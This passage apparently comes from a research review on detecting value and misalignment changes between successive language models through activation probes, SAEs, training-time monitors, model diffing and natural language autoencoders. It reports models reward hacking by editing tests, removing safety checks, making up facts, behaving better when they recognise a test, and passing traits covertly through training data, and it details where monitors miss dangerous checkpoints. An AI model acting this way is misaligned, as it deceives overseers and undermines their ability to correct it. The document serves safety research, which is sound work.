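Here $u$ is the combination of universal features active on some input, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are projections specific to each model. If $u$ is the same in both models, a single affine map can approximately convert one model's activation into the other's. In the paper's tests, vectors from Gemma 2B could steer the larger Gemma 9B, for example toward talking about dogs.

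Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different developers, so Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that partial transfer doesn't require the same data or tokenizer. But the assumption that both models activate the same features equally strongly is a problem for judging values. Suppose the predecessor represents a flattering answer as dishonest and the successor doesn't. A map fitted on neutral text could be accurate and still fail on flattering answers. The developer is looking for that failure, but an inaccurate map would fail in the same way. Comparing the map's errors on flattering answers with its errors on other unusual but harmless text would help distinguish the two causes.

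In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transfer labels as well as directions between models. They start from a "concept atlas", an SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose latents already have descriptions. They run a new model on the same texts, record each feature's strongest activation in each text, and learn how the new model's features relate to the atlas. A user can then pick latents related to "secrets and deception" and find the matching features in Llama, or steer Llama toward the concept. A form of orthogonal Procrustes worked best of the five mapping methods they compared. They estimate that reusing the atlas makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper.

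A developer could use the predecessor's labeled SAE as the reference for every later model. Like any frozen SAE, it would be better for studying known values than for finding new ones.

Researchers have also used a crosscoder to translate persona vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" from Llama to Qwen. One can write the Llama vector as a weighted sum of the shared latents' Llama decoder vectors, then apply the same weights to their Qwen decoder vectors. This loses any part of the trait that the shared latents don't capture. These traits are closer to values than sentiment is, but the best figure for how well such vectors transfer still comes from Murphy and Brostow, whose rotation preserved 57% of the native effect.

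### Probes for ethical frameworks

The most discouraging result about values comes from Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through moral questions in four steps. Another model estimated how much each step drew on five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and Kantian deontology, which judges them by duties. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this mix from each model's activations and tested each probe on the other model. The table gives the error as KL divergence.

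| Prediction | Error on Llama | Error on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probe | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| The model's average mix, with no probe | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe from the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The carried probes' error was 47.6% higher than the native probe's on Llama and 32.5% higher on Qwen. They did worse than always predicting each model's average mix, so they transferred no useful information about the frameworks.

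Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations are mostly specific to each model. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because they describe no map between the two models. Both models have activations of 8,192 numbers, so one model's probe can run directly on the other, but the coordinates are unrelated, so a probe for a perfectly shared concept would probably fail too. Repeating the test with the probe rule would show whether the frameworks themselves fail to transfer.

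### Moral foundations in 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built directions separately in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in the assistant version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To get the direction for each foundation, they averaged a model's activations on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios.

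In every base model, each of the five directions separated Reddit posts that people had labeled with its foundation from other posts with an AUROC above 0.55, which is a low bar. Steering worked more consistently, shifting the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

Later training changed these directions differently in each family. In Llama 3.1 8B, the care direction separated the posts better after training, and steering along the foundations had about three times as much effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five directions separated the posts less well, and steering had less effect in every Qwen model. Directions with the same name can therefore influence behavior much more strongly in one model than in another.

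The study shows that the same method finds usable moral directions in many models, and that pretraining alone is enough to produce them. A predecessor's care direction will therefore probably have some counterpart in its successor. But Yu and colleagues didn't carry any direction from one model to another, so they didn't test whether the directions correspond. One model's care direction might mostly track physical suffering and another's emotional distress, and both could pass these tests. The researchers found separate SAE features for the two in Llama.

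Directions built from short scenarios can also fail on other text. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical moral post scored lower than the baseline in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, so the direction pointed the wrong way there. In the assistant version, this happened in only 4% of layers. A developer who compared the two models at one of the affected layers could mistake this failure for a reversal of values.

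Researchers can also compare how moral directions relate to one another within each model, which doesn't require a map between the models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in three models from the research institute Ai2. The average cosine similarity between probes was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This pattern was similar in dense and mixture-of-experts models, though all three models had the same tokenizer and similar training data.

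The overlap means part of any "care" direction may respond to moral content in general. A successor could match the predecessor on that shared part and still differ in how it treats care specifically. A developer should therefore check that a carried-over care direction responds more to care than to loyalty or authority.

### Different kinds of good

A direction for moral value may also pick up things unrelated to morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic "good". They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

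Some models rated the grammar of sentences about immoral acts lower than that of sentences about moral ones. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and one about funding clean water 9.29. Its grammar ratings correlated with people's moral ratings (0.45). In a second set of sentences, which mentioned watches and other objects of known price, its ratings of economic value followed the morality of the action (0.73) more closely than the real price (0.30). Its moral ratings were accurate, so morality influenced the ratings of grammar and economic value, but not the other way around.

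The same overlap appeared in the activations. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. To test whether this affected the ratings, Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activations while the model judged prices. The correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They call this ablation, but it flips the component's sign instead of removing it. Removing the component didn't give reliable results in their validation tests. The experiment therefore shows that the moral direction influences the other judgments, but not that removing it would fix them.

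Entanglement varies between models and can change from one generation to the next. The correlation between grammar ratings and morality was 0.37 in Qwen2.5 72B but only 0.04 in Qwen3 32B. The number of parameters didn't predict the degree of entanglement. Entanglement also appeared in the activations of base models, so it doesn't depend on assistant training.

This makes it risky to conclude that a matched direction represents the same value. Suppose the predecessor's direction for "good" mixes morality with grammar, and the successor's doesn't. The two would agree on well-written examples, so the carried probe would appear to work very well. They would disagree on a kind act described in broken English, or a cruel one in polished prose. Testing on sentences like those of Cho and colleagues, in which the kinds of good vary independently, would reveal the mismatch.

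### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and it is how the cat-loving test model got its trait. In one experiment, they prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune another copy of GPT-4.1 nano. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

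The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, for example, didn't pick up the trait. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights, could pass traits to each other.

A short derivation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

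$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. For example, a model might have two weights and output the weighted sum of its two inputs. If the teacher's weights have changed by (1, 2) and the input is (3, −1), the outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product with (1, 2) is still positive, at 0.1. If the student has different starting weights, it has a different $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

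The result covers only one small training step, and in practice the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too.

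Filtering the predecessor's output for bad content may therefore not be enough when the successor starts from the predecessor's weights or from the same base model. In this case, a developer can also project the change in activations onto the predecessor's trait directions, without fitting a map between the two models. A small projection would be only weak reassurance, since Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks learned by imitating another model were harder to detect from activations.

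A successor with a new base model is much less likely to inherit traits this way, but it can still learn them from the content of the text. If the predecessor's answers flatter the user, a model trained to imitate them will probably learn to flatter, whatever weights it started from.

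## Whether internal features change before behavior does

If a successor's features change before its behavior does, a developer could stop a bad training run before the model does any harm. "Before" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A feature might change at an earlier training step than behavior does. It might change with a smaller share of bad training data than behavior does. Or it might change in a finished model that passes the developer's tests but misbehaves in ways those tests don't cover.

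### Smaller doses of bad data

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment has the best evidence on how the amount of bad training data matters. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, using insecure code and subtly wrong health advice in separate series. Mild misalignment appeared at 75% bad examples for code and 25% for health advice. But the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active at 5%, when misalignment scores were still 0%.

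The researchers trained a separate model to completion for each proportion of bad data, so this result doesn't show the order of events within a training run. It suggests that a model trained on slightly contaminated data can show what more of the same data would do. However, they knew which latent to watch because they had already studied heavily contaminated models.

### A model that passed the main test

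Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests that check a program. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of it. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which counts only malicious answers and those that promote illegal or unethical acts. On other tests, it was more likely than a model trained without reward hacking to give confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and make up facts about events after its training data ended.

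The toxic persona latent was more active in this model than in the comparison model, though less than in the broadly misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" of an early warning. But the model's behavior had already changed, so the latent gave an early warning only relative to a test that didn't cover the change. Steering with the latent increased removal of safety checks and made-up facts, but not deception about tools, so the latent probably accounts for only some of the new behavior.

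### A monitor built from seven traits

To find out what changes first during training, researchers have to measure both features and behavior at many checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues did this with directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, write five instructions that express a trait and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1.
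2. Every 10 training steps, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations at the last token. Call the result $\bar h^{(k)}$ at step $k$.
3. Compute how far the model has moved along each direction, relative to the size of its original average activation:
$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}.$$
4. Give the seven numbers to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and have it predict the share of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

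For example, suppose the average activation moves from (30, 40), which has length 50, to (27, 41). If the direction for harmlessness is (0.6, 0.8), the movement along it is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1. Dividing by 50 gives −0.02, a small move away from harmlessness.

The researchers trained a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 48 fine-tuning runs on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless mathematics problems. To measure actual misalignment, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions once each and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 were usable.

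They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other datasets. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares this monitor with others that use different information.

| Information the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
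| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated properties, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions as the monitor's full set of seven traits. The comparison is unfair to SAEs because the one tested was tiny and took only seconds to train.

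### Early, late and simultaneous alarms

In 24 of the 36 runs, the model became dangerous, meaning its misalignment rate crossed 6%. Of these, the first alarm came before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after the crossing in four. The mean lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

Nghiem and colleagues report that the alarm came at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 runs, and that it was mostly concurrent with the crossing. In 16 of those 20 runs the two coincided, so the alarm gave advance warning in four. It came after the crossing in the remaining four runs, which means it also came at or after the crossing in 20 of 24.

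The monitor's error counts imply that all four early alarms came from fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The alarm was one checkpoint early in all three Llama runs and two checkpoints early in one Qwen run. Of the four late alarms, three came from Gemma on subtle misinformation and one from a Qwen run on financial advice. A developer therefore couldn't count on an early warning with a new model or dataset.

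The ties result partly from the design. The forest learned to predict misalignment at the same checkpoint, so a perfect forest would never give an early alarm. Some internal change could still come before the change in behavior. Researchers could look for one by training the forest to predict the misalignment rate 20 steps later.

### A benign control and three failures

For a stricter test, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset that encourages reckless extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned all four models on each version of the dataset. Models trained on the reckless answers had final misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on the careful answers.

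In Llama, the careful answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worse on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

Transfer to new models was unreliable. A forest trained on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B, even though its training data included a smaller Qwen model. It missed none in Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. Training the forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. A developer who reuses a predecessor's monitor on a larger successor could therefore get no alarms from a dangerous run.

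The monitor also never raised an alarm when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, probably because it measures movement from the starting point and these models had little further to move. A reference panel of earlier models has the same weakness, because it also treats a fault that was there from the start as normal. Retraining the forest didn't solve the problem, since at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15% the retrained version flagged every safe checkpoint as well as every dangerous one.

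The monitor failed less severely when the training method changed. The main experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Under full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The activations moved as far in 10 steps as they had in about 60 steps with LoRA, so the calibration from the LoRA runs no longer fitted.

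A forest also has to be trained on examples of dangerous models. When the researchers left out the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data, three of the four models had at most three dangerous checkpoints left for training. The monitor then missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the harmful-advice runs. To build such a monitor, a developer would have to misalign some models on purpose, and the monitor might still fail on a kind of misalignment those models don't have.

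### How often an alarm would be right

In the main test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. A developer who doesn't deliberately train on bad data should see far fewer. If $p$ is the share of dangerous checkpoints, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}.$$

The table applies the monitor's error rates to 10,000 checkpoints.

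| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 5% | 491 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |

The single "evil" persona vector would do much worse. With 5% dangerous checkpoints, only about 17% of its alarms would be right.

These figures may be too pessimistic for the trait monitor, because all five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed safe had none, but they contained only 156 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, a monitor with an underlying false-alarm rate of 1.9% would produce no false alarms in that many checkpoints about 5% of the time.

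An alarm that is right a third of the time can still be useful if it leads to a full behavioral test instead of an immediate decision to stop training. The monitor only has to process each prompt once, so it needs much less compute than a test that requires generating and grading answers.

### Predicting the change from the training data

The earliest possible warning would come before training starts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task of predicting unintended behavior at that point, using only the original model and the training data.

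Persona vectors are one candidate for an internal feature that changes before behavior does. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found that movement along a trait's persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model came to show that trait. They proposed running the original model on the training examples, projecting its activations onto the vectors, and flagging datasets that scored high on a bad trait.

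In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how well persona vectors warn of misalignment when the training data is false but not obviously harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, misalignment rose from 4% with mildly wrong answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The datasets' persona vector scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose too, so they would have given a useful warning in this experiment.

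The warning failed when only the framing of a falsehood changed. The researchers generated two datasets for each of 12 false facts. In one, the model that wrote the answers was told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In the other, the answers described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both kinds had similar scores on all eight persona vectors, so the scores indicated that the data was false but not how much misalignment it would cause.

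Another internal measure did correlate with the harm. After training on the first kind of dataset, the models that became most misaligned were those in which a truthfulness probe still scored the true fact well above the false one. The correlation was 0.96, excluding a fact about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern. This measure requires a model already trained on the data, so it can't replace a check of the data itself.

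A developer watching for a bad trait has to track how active the trait's direction is, because the mere presence of the direction is not a warning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and that vectors from those early checkpoints can still steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

Behavioral tests can also help predict how a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait on prompts like the training data and on prompts from other domains. The two rates often had a linear relationship after a probit transform, which converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 2.3%, 16% and 50% become −2, −1 and 0. A developer could therefore test a model on prompts like its training data, where the trait is easiest to see, and estimate how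 often it will appear in other domains. These prompts can also reveal misalignment that general tests miss, as in work by Dubiński and colleagues, described by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, where diluting the bad data or adding benign training hid the misalignment only from the general tests.

### When misalignment appears in training

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, measured when misalignment appears relative to the skill that fine-tuning is meant to teach. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others with one seed. At the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment, the models in these seven runs had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. One DeepSeek run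 reached this level at step 8 of 40, and its alignment then worsened sharply.

This leaves a period in which the model has nearly finished learning the task but still passes the alignment test. An internal warning would be most useful then, but Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure internals, so their results don't show whether any feature changes in that period. The onset they report also depends on their test, because they treated a checkpoint as safe if it had no statistically significant difference from the secure-code model. A larger test might have found a difference sooner.

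*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) also describes earlier work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior and got worse last, after style and persona had changed. They also saw a warning during training, when the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights, peaked before behavior changed.

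Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, couldn't find a reliable signal of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. They looked for a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. To detect a turn, they computed the cosine between two vectors, one from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and the other from the current weights to the weights five steps later. A straight path gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1.

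A spike appeared around step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't match the change in misalignment and didn't recur in the later phases. The cosine rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient norms were no more consistent. These results come from only one model, but they show that a developer can't assume these signals will work for every run.

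Another possible signal is a loss of variety in the characters a model can play. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 73% of its ratings were at either end of the scale, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 19% before either. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent, although training on secure code also produced much of this effect.

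They then looked for a matching change in the activations of Qwen3-235B. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th main direction, the participation ratio

$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

measures how many directions carry most of the variation between characters. Three directions with equal variance give 3, but variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. In the last layer, the ratio fell to 10.5% below its original value after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra fall was only half a point. Costa and Vicente compared finished models from one training run each, so they couldn't tell whether the collapse came before misalignment.

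### An insensitive test can create a false lead

Rao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argue that some changes in language models look sudden because the measurements are coarse, and look gradual on a finer scale. A coarse behavioral test could similarly miss early changes in behavior, making an internal change appear to come first.

Suppose the harmfulness of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and a test counts only answers more than three standard deviations above the original average. If fine-tuning moves the whole curve up by half a standard deviation, the share of answers that count rises from 0.13% to 0.62%. More than half the time, a test of 100 answers would still include none that count. A measure of an internal feature that moved by the same half standard deviation could show the change clearly when averaged over many tokens. The feature would then seem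 to change first, even though behavior had changed at the same time.

OpenAI's result with 5% bad data is open to this objection because it compares a continuous average with a score that counts only clearly bad answers. So are the trait monitor's early alarms. If a checkpoint's true misalignment rate is 8%, there is a 31% chance that at most four of its 72 answers will be misaligned, in which case the test will label it safe. An alarm at that checkpoint would then seem to come one step before the change in behavior, even though the checkpoint was already misaligned.

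A more sensitive measure is useful even if features and behavior change together. But in that case a better behavioral test could give the same warning without access to the model's internals. To find out whether features really change first, researchers could run the following experiment:

1. Fine-tune several models on bad data and several on matched good data, with different seeds, and save a checkpoint at every step around the time when misalignment usually appears.
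2. Choose the internal measure in advance, using other runs.
3. Write a harmful and a harmless answer to each of several hundred prompts, including some that resemble the training data. At every checkpoint, compute how much more probable the harmful answer has become relative to the harmless one. This gives a continuous measure of behavior with no sampling noise.
4. Set the thresholds for both measures so that each raises false alarms in the same small share of the good-data runs.
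5. Compare when each measure first crosses its threshold in the bad-data runs.

If the internal measure no longer changes first, the original behavioral test was too coarse. If it still changes first in most runs, the feature changes before it has much effect on these answers. The researchers could then resume training from that point with a penalty that holds the feature at its original level. If misalignment appears later than it did without the penalty, or not at all, the early change probably helps to cause it. The same design would work for dose if the researchers varied the share of bad data instead of the training step. None of the studies described here made this comparison, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future research whether their approach can find misalignment before it shows in behavior.

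## What internal comparison finds that behavioral tests miss

There is some evidence that comparing two models' internals reveals differences that comparing their answers would miss. Researchers using a crosscoder found GPT-OSS's unusual copyright refusals without looking for them. Agents given results from the Activation Difference Lens identified a model's training topic more often than agents that could only chat with the model. But ordinary behavioral tests are easier to outperform than methods that search the models' answers for unexpected differences.

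### Letting a language model compare the answers

In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two such methods. Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chats, and produce a list of hypotheses about how the models differ. One of them uses only language models:

1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
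2. The method groups similar differences, ignoring which model each one refers to.
3. A language model summarizes each group as a single hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The method assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the differences in the group point to. If fewer than 65% point to the same model, it drops the group.

The other method applies an SAE to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. It feeds Llama the two models' prompts and answers, then finds the SAE latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. If the two models gave identical answers, Llama's activations would be identical too, even if the models had produced those answers in different ways. Both methods therefore compare outputs, so the study's title is not evidence against comparing the models' own internals.

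A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge sees a difference of that kind, and its accuracy $a$ is how often the difference points to the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into a score equivalent to

$$f\,(2a-1).$$

Ranking hypotheses by a score that combines frequency and accuracy can put a rare but important change far down the list. In one experiment, the hypothesis that a model gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, for a score of 0.034. The hypothesis that the same model gave shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a score of 0.73, so it would rank far higher.

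### Two successes and a failure

That experiment compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed the harmful advice. Only the method based on language models showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 and that the fine-tuned model made more things up.

In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared two real releases, the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found differences that Google had not documented. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style, while the preview used more structured formatting. A direct count confirmed the difference in formatting. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's, and mathematical notation appeared in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. Anyone with API access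 to both models could have found these changes without seeing their weights.

The remaining experiment used a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this assumption. Both found real side effects of the fine-tuning, which were shorter and less detailed answers that occasionally repeated text or broke off. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated its assumption in the answers they collected. Few of the prompts gave it a reason to, and even on those the assumption showed only rarely and inconsistently.

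They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption but didn't test this. Prompts written to bring out assumptions about gender might also have revealed it, if someone had thought to write them.

Output comparisons can also miss a rare behavior even when it appears in the text. If it appears in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no cases, and a single case probably wouldn't form a group.

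### Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internal representations, which the company believed was the first such audit of a frontier model. Anthropic used one frozen SAE to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on several sets of prompts.

On tests of misaligned behavior, several of the latents whose activity increased most were related to fake or fictional content. Anthropic took this as a sign of growing evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. On a sycophancy test, latents for factual explanation became more active, which fits the model's less sycophantic behavior. Latents for harmful AI personas and for descriptions of misaligned AIs became less active on misalignment tests. On random chat prompts, most of the large changes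 were in latents for chat formatting.

The model also said more often during training that it was being tested, so the main finding was already hinted at in its behavior. Access to the internals let Anthropic test whether this recognition was making the model look safer than it was. Anthropic used steering to suppress related directions and repeated the tests. On one set of 100 scenarios, the unsteered model never misbehaved, but suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misbehavior to as much as 8 or 9%. Suppressing random latents had no such effect. On two other sets, the rate rose to a few percent or stayed at zero.

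The predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the successor's improvement. Anthropic suppressed only the successor's awareness, which puts the successor at a disadvantage in this comparison, but steering may not have removed all of that awareness, which would favor the successor. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions mixed awareness with ethical behavior, in which case suppressing them would affect both.

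The audit found no increase in latents related to deception or secrecy, and Anthropic warns that this is not conclusive.

### Amplifying a difference in outputs

The SAE comparison covered only checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5. To compare it with Sonnet 4 directly, Anthropic used a method that reads outputs, logit diff amplification. If $z^A$ and $z^B$ are the scores that the predecessor and successor give to each possible next token, the method generates text from

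$$z^B + \alpha\,(z^B - z^A).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, every difference between the models doubles. Suppose a model can give a blunt reply or a polite one, and the blunt reply's score is 5 lower than the polite one's in the predecessor and 3 lower in the successor. The predecessor gives the blunt reply 0.7% of the time, and the successor gives it 4.7% of the time. In the amplified model, the blunt reply's score is only 1 lower, so it appears 27% of the time, often enough for a small test to find it.

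The amplified model was indeed blunter, and it also recognized tests more often and sooner. This method therefore detected the same growth in evaluation awareness without reading any activations. It requires the models' scores for every token, which developers have but customers often can't get.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE can report only what is in its dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each latent means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads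 the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2 .$$

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80%.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude. After that, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the description's ordinary meaning.

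The descriptions can also be causally linked to behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", a description of its activation already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

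### What the descriptions added for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, often before any plausible clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

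In another case, researchers gave the model a calculator that wrongly returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this interpretation. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive.

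In both cases the odd behavior was plain in the outputs, and the internals helped explain it. Evaluation awareness is different because a model may not state it. The NLA detected signs of it on several tests where the model's text never mentioned being tested. These signs were rarer in real use and when the researchers steered against awareness, and usually when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model recognizes a test.

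Individual NLA descriptions are unreliable. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. It often made false claims about the input, and training didn't make them less common. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading the input, but they have no such check for claims about what the model suspects or intends.

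The descriptions are in English, so a developer could compare a predecessor's descriptions with its successor's without mapping one model's coordinates to the other's. But each model would have its own NLA, and two NLAs might describe the same thing differently, just as two SAEs of one model learn different latents.

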